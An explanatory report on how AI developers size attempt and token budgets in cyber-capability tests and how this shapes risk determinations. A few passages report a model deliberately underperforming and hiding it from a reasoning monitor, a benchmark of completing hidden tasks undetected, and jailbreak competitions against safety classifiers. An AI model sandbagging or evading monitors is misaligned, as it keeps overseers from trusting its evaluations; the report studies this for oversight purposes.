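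New challenges alone probably can't explain the change in Sol's score. If Irregular had only added 29 challenges and Sol had repeated its July results on the rest, Sol would have had to solve 15 of the new ones, or more than half, after solving a tenth of the July set. The number of Elite challenges also fell from nine to seven, so Irregular did more than add challenges. Chance may also have contributed. If Sol's underlying success rate had stayed the same, its scores on two sets of this size would still differ by this much about 9% of the time.

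Irregular may also have allowed Sol more time or tokens in September. It sets a budget for each challenge but does not publish it. Sol's results on Irregular's other tests give some reason to doubt this. On CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks, Sol's average success rate was 28% in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and 27% in the September comparison. On shorter vulnerability challenges, the rate fell from 91% to 85%. A general increase in budgets should have raised these scores too, although Irregular could have changed the limits for FrontierCyber alone.

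Comparing Astra's September score with Sol's July score exaggerates the improvement. Astra's success rate was four times Sol's July rate but only about two and a half times Sol's rate on the version of the benchmark used for Astra.

Irregular also estimates that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol across its tests, assuming the same price per token. If both models had the same token limit, that limit could have put Sol further behind. AISI's hypothetical example, in which each doubling of the budget adds 5.4 percentage points, gives a rough idea of how much a larger budget might help. At that rate, tripling Sol's budget would raise its score from 15% to about 24%, and matching Astra's 38% would take about 19 times the original budget. Scores on FrontierCyber may rise with budget at a very different rate, but if 19 times the tokens were enough, a well-funded attacker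 could probably afford them.

#### Irregular found a limit that OpenAI's runs passed

In Irregular's tests, Astra made no successful attack on a fully hardened target and solved none of the Elite challenges. It exploited a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so the exploit would not have compromised the browser in ordinary use. OpenAI's expert-led runs, by contrast, produced a complete exploit for a browser's standard release.

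A larger budget could explain why OpenAI's test gave stronger evidence of Critical capability than Irregular's did. OpenAI let Astra work on a browser for 41 hours with up to 64 subagents, whereas Irregular had to divide its testing among 226 challenges. But the targets and scaffolds also differed, so the browser may have been easier to exploit, or Codex may have suited Astra better than Irregular's scaffold did. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular's tests alone, it would have had a plausible case for keeping Astra below Critical, so a determination can depend heavily on the evidence a developer collects.

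CyScenarioBench shows the model's improvement more clearly, because extra attempts do not raise an average success rate. Astra averaged 59%, more than twice Sol's 27%, and solved nine of ten scenarios at least once, compared with six for Sol. Astra was hardly better at avoiding detection (52% against Sol's 51%), which could limit its usefulness against a network with active defenders.

### AISI's attacks on simulated networks

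AISI tested GPT-5.5 and Sol on its cyber ranges before Sol's release. According to OpenAI, Sol completed one range, The Last Ones, in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally capable models would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the results suggest, but don't prove, that Sol is more capable.

Even if the measured rates are correct, they mostly show that Sol was more reliable than GPT-5.5. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, close to Sol's 70% chance in a single attempt. An attacker who could restart without being noticed could get nearly the same result from GPT-5.5 by running it five times.

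Neither model completed Doing Life, a 23-step range with somewhat stronger defences. Sol got as far as step 21 in three of its ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in one. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access and someone told it to attack. That capability falls well short of the Critical threshold, which concerns hardened targets.

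Zero Energy is closer to that threshold. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026) describes it as a simulated company network whose security design had been reviewed. AISI left no deliberate way in, so the model has to find its own. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, while Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

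Success was also cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in compute, so an attacker would not need a state's budget to repeat it many times. However, AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

Given these results, luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Sol and Astra. But Sol may still have some chance of solving the range, since a model that succeeds 20% of the time would fail 12 times in a row about 7% of the time. Sol has also tended to need more tokens than Astra for the same work, so it would probably run out first if both had the same limit. To measure the effect of the budget, AISI would have to keep raising Sol's limit and see whether it got further into the network.

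AISI published these results three months after OpenAI's determination, so they did not influence it. But they support the decision, especially on the part of the Critical threshold that concerns complete attacks on hardened targets.

### A lower bound on what the models can do

OpenAI describes the results in Astra's system card as a lower bound. It says that longer attempts, different scaffolds, or more prompting or fine-tuning could bring out abilities that its tests missed. Missed abilities would not change Astra's cyber determination, because Critical is already the highest level. For a model placed below Critical, like Sol, the tests may have stopped too soon to find abilities that would have raised its level.

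A larger budget would not reveal an ability that a model was deliberately hiding. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Sol an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, and Sol's accuracy did not fall. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. On one test of dangerous knowledge, the monitor caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this does not show that it chooses to underperform on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably, which will make it harder to trust future tests that rule out a capability, whatever their budget.

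In several of its biology tests, OpenAI already adjusts for another cause of underestimation, refusals, by counting them as correct answers to get a conservative upper bound. On one set of questions about laboratory work, Astra scored 63%, below the indicative threshold of 80%, but 90% after the adjustment. OpenAI reports no similar upper bound for its cyber tests to account for an attacker who can afford more attempts or tokens than the tester.

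## What attempt counts and reasoning settings does Anthropic use?

In its cyber tests of models from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran one to 30 trials per task and mostly reported the average success rate of a single attempt. It tested Mythos Preview at default reasoning effort with extended thinking off, although the model could still reason through a separate tool. Anthropic defines its formal cyber threshold in words, and no published test score determines whether a model has crossed it.

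### Two cyber tiers outside the Responsible Scaling Policy

Since at least October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had no cyber threshold that requires stronger safeguards. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic tied ASL-3, a stricter set of security and deployment measures, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to autonomous research (as summarised in AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*). Anthropic added thresholds in March 2025 and revised others in 2026, but only for weapons and AI research. The cyber definition that the Frontier Model Forum quotes came from a list of capabilities that Anthropic was still investigating and for which it had not yet settled on a threshold or safeguards.

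Anthropic's formal cyber thresholds are the two tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, a Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with attacks that use known techniques, but large operations still need human input to succeed. A Tier 2 model can conduct operations "completely and autonomously", develop novel offensive capabilities and adapt to keep its access to a target.

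Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 in June 2026. It also placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 in September, but wrote in the *System Card* (2026) for that release that the model was "getting closer to Tier 2". Anthropic had "yet to see novel offensive capability". "Novel" must mean more than finding new vulnerabilities, because Anthropic had reported in April that Mythos Preview could find zero-days on its own and often turn them into working exploits. It may mean new attack techniques, but the definition is unclear.

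By 1 September, the date on the Mythos 5.1 card, OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest level, Critical, partly because of zero-day exploits. A model can reach Critical through vulnerability work alone, whereas Anthropic's Tier 2 also requires the model to run whole operations. The two companies could therefore classify the same model differently even if they agreed on every test result.

### What the tests decide

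The tiers help determine which safeguards Anthropic develops before a broad release, but its most important cyber decisions have gone beyond them. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to secure their own and open-source software. Rathod (2026) describes this as a judgement call that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require. Anthropic monitored the partners' use for signs of misuse but did not block it.

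Anthropic released the next model in two forms with the same weights. Fable 5 is available to everyone, and its classifiers, which detect risky requests, pass cyber work to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and went only to trusted partners. The November models follow the same pattern. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

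Some safeguards depend on how a model compares with other Claude models. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because it was much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. For such a decision, giving all the models the same budget matters more than giving them a large one. But a small budget can still mislead, because newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens, and two models that look similar after 300 turns might be far apart after 3,000.

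#### Attempts to break the safeguards

Fable 5's release depended on its safeguards, so the number of attempts used to test them mattered too. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", which is more specific about an attacker's effort than anything in its capability tests.

In a public competition, participants made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. They found two ways to complete individual tasks but no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. A private competition on Fable 5 itself produced 2,000 submissions and no successes. If those submissions were typical and independent, they rule out success rates above about 0.15%. An attacker with a 0.1% chance per attempt could still expect 100 successes in 100,000 attempts. Participants also had no programmatic access to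 the model, which prevented highly automated attacks.

AISI's testers needed a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single offensive cyber questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably.

### Settings from Opus 4.5 to Mythos 5.1

The settings in the table come from Anthropic's system cards, and the scores come from the cards and *Section 3*, an online summary that gives the values in the Mythos Preview charts.

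| Model | Test | Trials per task and scoring | Limit per attempt | Thinking and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Cybench, 35 CTFs | 30, pass@1 | Not given | Thinking off, "think" tool, default effort | 89%, 96%, 100% |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cybench, 35 CTFs | 10, pass@1 | Not given | Thinking off, "think" tool, default effort | 100% |
| | CyberGym, 1,507 known flaws | 1, pass@1 | Not given | Same | 83% |
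| | Firefox 147, 50 crash categories | 5, average | Not given | Same | 72% full exploits |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | ExploitBench, 41 flaws | 5, average markers reached | 300 turns | Not given | 10.4 of 16 |
| | CyberGym, 1,507 known flaws | 1, pass@1 | Not given | Not given | 84% |
| | Firefox 147, 50 crash categories | 5, average | Not given | Not given | 88% full exploits |
| | OSS-Fuzz, about 830 entry points | Not given | Not given | Not given | Top grade on 13 |
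| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | ExploitBench, 41 flaws | 5, average markers reached | 300 turns | Not given | 11.8 of 16 |
| | Firefox 147, 50 crash categories | 5, average | Not given | Not given | 98% full exploits |
| | OSS-Fuzz, about 830 entry points | Not given | Not given | Not given | Top grade on 17 |
| | ExploitGym, 869 known flaws | Not given | 2 and 6 hours | Not given | Better than Mythos 5 |

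Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and 5.1 without their cyber safeguards, so classifier refusals did not lower the scores. Anthropic gives more detail about the number of attempts than about their length, and none of these cards gives a token limit for the company's own cyber tests.

### What 30 trials scored as pass@1 can show

Anthropic's reduction from 30 trials to 10 gave Mythos Preview no advantage or disadvantage on Cybench, because extra trials do not raise a pass@1 score on average. Fewer trials do make the result for each challenge less certain. Ten successes out of 10 on a challenge show with 95% confidence only that the model's success rate is at least about 74%, whereas 30 out of 30 would show that it is at least about 90%. Taken together, the 350 runs are very strong evidence that the model nearly always succeeds.

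What a persistent attacker could do depends on how the successes are spread across the challenges. Anthropic ran 30 trials on each challenge with Opus 4.5, so it had the data to show that spread, but readers cannot work it out from the model's 89% average.

The scoring method can also exaggerate one model's lead over another. Aiworld.eu contrasts Opus 4.6, which reached about 100% on pass@30, with Mythos Preview, which reached that score on the first attempt. But Anthropic later found that it had marked some successful submissions as wrong, and its corrected chart shows both models at 100% on pass@1.

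Cybench has 40 challenges, and Anthropic left out five because of infrastructure limits. Mythos Preview solved the other 35, so it would have scored 87.5% even if it had failed all five. Anthropic stopped running Cybench for later models because the benchmark no longer distinguished between them.

#### One attempt at each CyberGym task

In CyberGym, the model has to reproduce a known flaw from a general description. One attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks is enough to measure the average score to within about two percentage points, so the difference between Mythos Preview's 83.1% and Mythos 5's 83.8% is too small to show that either model is better. A single attempt per task also doesn't show how much a second or third would help.

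#### When attempts fail in the same way

The Firefox test shows why trials may be less independent than they seem. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview crashes from 50 categories and asked it to build an exploit, running five trials per category. The target lacked the browser's process sandbox, so success would not mean control of an ordinary user's computer. The model produced a full exploit in 72% of the 250 trials, but almost every success used the same two bugs.

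When Anthropic removed those bugs, the pass@1 for full exploits fell to 4.4%. If every attempt had the same chance, 50 attempts would produce at least one full exploit 89% of the time. An attacker working on a private copy of Firefox could easily make that many attempts.

With the two bugs removed, Sonnet 4.6's combined rate of partial and full success rose from 4.4% to 12%. Anthropic suspects that the model recognised the bugs as promising but could not exploit them, and explored other options more thoroughly once they were gone. If so, running the original test more times would have produced many failures of the same kind. Telling the model to try different bugs might have revealed more ability without extra runs.

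#### Prompting the model to keep going

Anthropic used ExploitBench to measure how much stopping early lowers models' scores. In one version of the test, the model worked until it stopped or reached 300 turns. In the other, called AutoNudge, the software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early without a full exploit. AutoNudge raised Mythos 5's average from 10.44 markers to 10.75 and Mythos 5.1's from 11.80 to 12.61. These modest gains came from turns that the budget already allowed.

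Anthropic also reports the share of markers reached across three attempts. With AutoNudge, Mythos 5 reached 67% of the markers in an average attempt and 78% across three, a gain of about 11 points. Opus 4.8 gained only about 5 points, so the gap between the two models would be wider if a developer allowed more attempts. Anthropic gives no scores for a limit above 300 turns, so the effect of longer attempts is unknown.

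### Does default effort understate ability?

Mythos Preview could still reason with "thinking off" because it had a "think" tool for writing out its reasoning between actions. The setting turned off extended thinking, which lets a model work through a problem before it responds. Anthropic had reason to be careful about this setting because in 2024 it had admitted that some earlier tests lacked chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step.

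Using default effort may have lowered the scores on every test except Cybench, where the score was 100%. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.6 models did better at higher effort on ExploitGym, which involves work similar to building an exploit from an unfamiliar Firefox bug. But Anthropic's April card gives no cyber scores at higher effort, so outsiders can't calculate the size of the effect.

The highest reasoning setting does not always produce the best results. Fable 5 did best at high rather than maximum effort on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business. On LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with thinking off and 13.9% with it on. LinuxArena measures stealth as well as skill, so the result is weak evidence about exploit development, but it does show that testers should try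 several settings.

### AISI's test of Mythos Preview

AISI gave Mythos Preview a much more clearly defined budget. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for harder CTFs and 100 million for cyber ranges. The model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level CTFs, with five runs per task.

Mythos Preview completed all of The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network attack, in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens. These results provide evidence, missing from Anthropic's own tests, that the token limit was restricting the model's performance.

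Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network. The summary of external testing in Anthropic's April card describes the failure as a bound on how much the model had improved. But it also calls the results a lower bound that more tokens would probably raise, so the failure does not establish the limit of the model's ability.

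By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, and it reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The improvement on The Last Ones could be due to chance, since two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real improvement, though AISI does not say how many attempts the earlier version had.

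This was a change of model, so it doesn't show that the earlier version would have succeeded with more tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger one released to Glasswing partners in April. The external tests in Anthropic's card used an early snapshot, so they probably understated the capabilities of the version the partners received. To rule out a capability, a developer would need to test the version it plans to release and allow enough tokens.

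AISI also tested early versions of Mythos 5, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts but did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI again expected higher token limits to improve the results.

### What can a budget change without a numerical line?

Anthropic sets no numerical threshold, so an extra success cannot automatically move a model into a higher tier. The attempt budget can still affect the decision, because Anthropic needs to know whether a model depends on people and whether it can develop novel attacks. A model that stops after a few hundred turns may appear to need human help, even if a simple program such as AutoNudge could tell it to continue. Anthropic has not yet seen novel offensive capability, but that finding depends partly on how long it let the model look for new attacks.

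There are good reasons to rely on judgement. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers find cyber thresholds hard to set and evaluate, and a numerical line based on a test like Cybench would quickly have become useless. Anthropic could also use evidence that did not fit a standard test, such as Mythos Preview's discoveries in real software. A developer that strictly followed a numerical rule might have done less than Anthropic, which restricted Mythos Preview without waiting for a formal requirement and later added stronger safeguards to Fable 5 even though it considered the underlying model Tier 1.

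Judgement is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic has not said publicly what result would move Mythos 5.1 into Tier 2, so outsiders cannot measure how close "getting closer" is. It has acknowledged a similar problem with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it said that ruling out that capability required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and in April it said the basis for its conclusion about Mythos Preview was hard to make clear to others. A company under commercial pressure could use the room that judgement leaves to avoid costly safeguards.

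METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a numerical cyber threshold. A model would reach it by solving, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that take a median human expert eight hours, at a cost no higher than hiring experts. METR wrote the framework as an example for developers, not as its view of an ideal policy.

Mythos Preview would probably have crossed that line even with a small budget. AISI found that the model solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, each estimated to take a person eight hours or more, every time, with only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Even if every token cost as much as Mythos 5.2's output, $40 per million, an attempt would cost $100, much less than a day of an expert's time. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI has few human timings for them, but a 100% success rate is far above 50%.

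Under METR's example, a developer would have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to such a model's advanced offensive abilities. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview had a similar effect, so a numerical rule might not have changed who could use it. But the rule would have let outsiders check the decision, and it would have bound Anthropic even if the company had preferred a wider release.

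## How do Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI set the budget?

Google DeepMind gave its 2025 Gemini models between 50 and 200 attempts at each hard challenge in its main cyber test, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported more than 30 attempts per task. But Google stopped most of these Gemini models after 40 steps, and it has not disclosed the longer limit it used for Gemini 3 Pro. It judged Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro to be below its critical level for cyber, although all three crossed a lower, early-warning threshold. Meta and xAI disclose much less about their test budgets.

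### Critical levels and early alerts

Google DeepMind calls the capability thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) critical capability levels, or CCLs. A model reaches the cyber CCL if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Before releasing such a model widely, Google needs a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

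Until September 2025, Google had two cyber CCLs, both about cost. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) defines one as drastically cutting the cost of complete attacks on organisations with limited security, and the other as cutting the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. The current definition doesn't include a tenfold threshold or any similar number, but Google still estimates costs to apply it. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), its staff studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate.

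Google's alert threshold is slightly below the critical capability level (CCL). Google tests models at intervals, and a model could reach the CCL between tests, so it needs an earlier warning. If a model crosses the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL and plan a response, which usually means stronger safeguards. If they think the CCL is still distant, they may move the alert threshold instead. If they cannot rule out that the model has reached the CCL, Google applies safeguards in case it has.

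The April 2026 framework lists inference compute among the enhancements Google tries to apply in its tests. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that others may work much harder to bring out a model's abilities than it does to assess them, so its tests have to be conservative. Like the 2025 version, the framework gives no minimum budget.

### Cyber tests from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.1

Google's main cyber test is its "key skills" benchmark, a set of CTFs that cover reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. The hard challenges are meant for experienced professionals. The table combines the two reports above with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).

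| Model | Cyber tasks | Attempts per task | Limit per attempt | Solved at least once | Determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Key skills, hard | 50, later 100 | 40 steps | At most 6 of 12 | Alert reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Key skills, hard | 50 | 40 steps | 4 of 12 | Alert reached, CCLs not reached |
| | Key skills, medium and easy | 32 to 46 | 40 steps | 17 of 28 and 6 of 8 | |
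| | Hack The Box, hard | 10 | Not given | 3 of 13 | |
| | In-house CTFs, medium | 20 | Not given | 13 of 13 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Key skills, hard | 75 | More than 40 steps, number not given | 11 of 12 | Alert reached, CCL not reached |
| | New multi-stage attacks | Probably 75 | Not given | 0 of 13 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Better than Gemini 3 Pro, no score given | Alert reached, CCL not reached |

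Google's large number of attempts is a strength. A model with a 1% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has a 53% chance of solving it at least once in 75 attempts, but only a 15% chance in the 16 attempts that OpenAI usually allows. If a model fails all 75 attempts, evaluators can rule out a per-attempt success rate above about 4% with 95% confidence.

Google allowed fewer attempts on Hack The Box, a set of practice machines for hackers. A model that fails one of these challenges ten times could still have a success rate of up to 26% on it. Google used the suite to help judge whether Gemini 2.5 Deep Think could carry out attacks by itself, but had dropped it by November 2025 because it added little to the key skills results.

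Extra attempts may have raised the scores of the 2.5 models. In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think solved four of the 12 hard challenges and did better on the benchmark than the 2.5 Pro models, which also had 50 attempts. In November, it reported that its 2.5 models had solved six of the 12. By then it had run 2.5 Pro 100 times per challenge and the smaller 2.5 Flash 200 times. Google did not explain the change, and it had also expanded the benchmark from 48 challenges to 50, so the extra attempts may not be the cause. The increase did not change the determination because 2.5 Pro had already crossed the alert threshold.

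Google DeepMind cautions that comparing Gemini 3 Pro's score of 11 out of 12 with earlier generations' scores isn't strictly fair, because the model benefited from more attempts, longer step limits and better tools. But it had 75 attempts, fewer than 2.5 Pro, so the number of attempts can't explain the improvement over that model. The step limit and the new tools, which included web search, could explain some of it. Gemini 3 Pro also solved two of the 11 challenges through unintended shortcuts. Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved both in the intended way.

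#### Thirteen failures and an unknown step limit

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 professional-level challenges, but Google kept it below the CCL mainly because it failed all 13 challenges in a newer set that simulates complete attacks. In these, the model has to explore a network, exploit a vulnerability, explore further and then exploit another. Outside testers also found that the model still struggled with hard tasks.

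The length of each attempt matters more for these challenges than for single puzzles, as AISI's 30-million-token minimum for The Last Ones suggests. If Google's limit was too short for a complete attack, all 75 attempts would have failed however capable the model was. A month after Google's report, Irregular allowed GPT-5.2-Codex 1,000 turns, so even a limit well above 40 steps could have been low for the time.

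Google could have addressed this by publishing the limit or showing how far the model got before it failed. It did give full details for a test of AI research skills, in which Gemini 3 Pro had 16 attempts of two hours each. Google called the results on the 13 new challenges preliminary and hoped to report more later. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card gives no results for them and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail, but that report came out three months before the newer model.

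### When can an early alert make up for a small budget?

Suppose a model reaches the CCL at a score of 60% and the alert threshold is 45%. A model that would score 62% with an attacker's budget might score only 50% with the tester's smaller one, which would still set off the alert and lead staff to look more closely. If the smaller budget lowered its score by 20 points instead of 12, it would score 42% and nobody would investigate.

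The 15-point gap leaves less room for error than this, because it also has to cover progress between tests. Suppose a model's true score is 55%, but a small budget lowers the measured score to 43%. The model is below the CCL, so the lack of an alert does no immediate harm. But if the next version improves by 10 points before Google runs its full tests again, it will pass the CCL without having set off the alert. Newer models also tend to gain more from extra budget, so a gap that is wide enough now may become too narrow within a year.

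A lower alert threshold doesn't help if the budget is too small for a model to finish the task, because the score stays at zero. The threshold also stops being useful once models routinely cross it. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed Google's cyber alert threshold in 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro crossed it too. For the two later models, the decision depended on the harder tests and on expert judgement. The Gemini 3 Pro report gives no second alert threshold for the 13 new challenges.

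Crossing the alert threshold led Google to put cyber safeguards in place and test more often, even though it believed its models were below the CCL. If a small budget caused Google to underestimate Gemini 3 Pro, those safeguards would have reduced the damage. However, Google did not have to produce the safety case that the CCL requires.

### The release of Gemini 3 Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode that uses extra inference compute to explore several ideas in parallel. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes it as an optional mode of that model. By contrast, Google gave the previous version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, its own card and a full set of safety tests because it was exceptionally different from 2.5 Pro. That version was also the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had additional training as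 well as more inference compute, so the compute may not have been the only reason it reached the threshold.

In February 2026, Google released a much stronger version of Gemini 3 Deep Think to subscribers and selected researchers, without a model card. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which was more than double Gemini 3 Pro's score. As thezvi recounts in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin asked whether he had missed the safety report. Calvin thought it would be "nuts" to skip one after such a large improvement. He also worried about the incentives if companies were criticized for disclosing risks but not for publishing nothing.

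After correcting its first statement, Google said that Deep Think's greater capability did not trigger the requirements of its Frontier Safety Framework, but that it had run additional safety tests anyway and would soon share them. thezvi welcomed the tests but considered both the delay and the claim that they were optional unacceptable.

Google's reading of its framework was hard to reconcile with its description of the rules. In November 2025, it had written that it would reassess a later version of a model that had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". More than doubling a score on a major benchmark looks material, though a puzzle score is weak evidence of hacking ability. The April 2026 framework requires reassessment only if Google also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Google's position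 would be easier to defend under this wording.

#### Could outsiders have built it themselves?

OpenAI's Noam Brown thought the critics were focusing on the wrong problem. He argued that if Deep Think was only Gemini 3 Pro with a scaffold that used more inference compute, anyone willing to pay could build something similar or stronger, so releasing it would add little risk beyond making a good scaffold easier to get. In his view, the mistake would have been to test the ordinary model without asking what it could do with, for example, $1,000 of inference and a very good scaffold.

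thezvi replied that Google should have run tests in either case. If outsiders could build an equally good scaffold, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one before releasing it. If they could not, Deep Think was a new capability and needed its own tests. He also argued that working out how to use a large amount of compute well is a big part of the cost. A product that lets anyone turn $1,000 into $1,000 worth of useful computation therefore makes a dangerous capability much easier to obtain.

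The new Deep Think turned out to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, not Gemini 3 Pro as both arguments assumed. Google launched 3.1 Pro only after the Deep Think upgrade, as Swagath reports in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (2026). Outsiders therefore lacked the underlying model when Deep Think came out and could not have built the same system. This weakens Brown's defence of the release, although his general point about testing with more compute still holds.

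Most of the improvement on ARC-AGI-2 also seems to have come from the new model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think, so the extra inference compute added about 7.5 points. The critics were right that Google had released a substantially more capable system without publishing safety results, but they were wrong to attribute most of the gain to the scaffold.

### Adjusting Deep Think's results for cost

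Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on cyber tasks with and without Deep Think, and published the results in the model card on 19 February. After accounting for inference costs, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think. Even with high levels of inference, Google DeepMind found no sign that Deep Think made the model more capable at these tasks.

The second conclusion matters more for a rule-out, because adjusting for cost can hide an increase in ability. Suppose an ordinary attempt has a 2% chance of success, and a Deep Think attempt costs ten times as much but has a 10% chance. Seven Deep Think attempts would cost as much as 70 ordinary ones, but the chance of at least one success would be 52%, compared with 76% for the ordinary attempts. Deep Think looks worse on this measure, even though an attacker who could afford 70 Deep Think attempts would almost certainly succeed.

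Adjusting for cost still makes sense because Google's threat model concerns how much cheaper AI makes an attack. A mode that costs more per success offers less of the help that the CCL describes. But the unadjusted result better indicates what a well-funded state could achieve.

Extra compute made no difference in Google's tests, while AISI's cyber scores rose steadily with larger budgets, possibly because the two used the compute differently. AISI gave models more room to act and learn from the results, whereas Deep Think mainly gives a model more ways to think about a problem. If Google kept the same step limit in both modes, Deep Think could not have helped with attacks that needed more steps. And if Google allowed as many attempts as it had for Gemini 3 Pro, the ordinary model could already try many different ideas. Google doesn't report scores, attempts, step limits or spending for either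 mode, so outsiders cannot check these explanations or tell how much compute "high levels of inference" means.

As of 23 November 2026, Google's index of model cards had no separate card for Gemini 3 Deep Think. Deep Think's February results appear only in a few sentences of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card. OpenAI treats its "pro" versions similarly.

### Gemini 4

On 30 September 2026, Google announced that a small group of cybersecurity partners would get Gemini 4 Argon first (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Google's framework lets it release a model to a few trusted testers without a full capability assessment if its internal reviewers accept the risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has separate sections on cyber threat models, the CCL assessment, elicitation and independent testing, whereas the Gemini 3.1 Pro card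 covered cyber in a few paragraphs.

Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October and advertised its "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). Nearly four weeks later, Google's model-card index listed Argon but not Carbon. Google may still have tested Carbon and published the results elsewhere, or it may have decided that its assessment of Argon still applied. If it relied on Argon's results, it would need to show that Carbon's cyber improvements did not undermine them.

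### Meta and xAI

Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how seven AI companies tested their models, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The number of attempts, step limits and token limits in Meta's cyber tests of Llama 4 do not appear to be public, so outsiders could not tell whether a low score came from the model's limited ability or from a small budget. The budget matters especially for Llama because Meta publishes the model's weights, so attackers can run it as often as their computers allow.

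xAI has made a clearer public judgement. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 was much better than earlier models at exploiting vulnerabilities, but that outside tests placed its ability to carry out complete attacks below that of a human professional. That comparison depends on whether testers look at reliability or cost. Suppose a professional needs 20 hours for an attack and charges $100 an hour, while a model succeeds in one attempt out of 20 at $10 each. The model is far less reliable, but each success costs $200 instead of $2,000.

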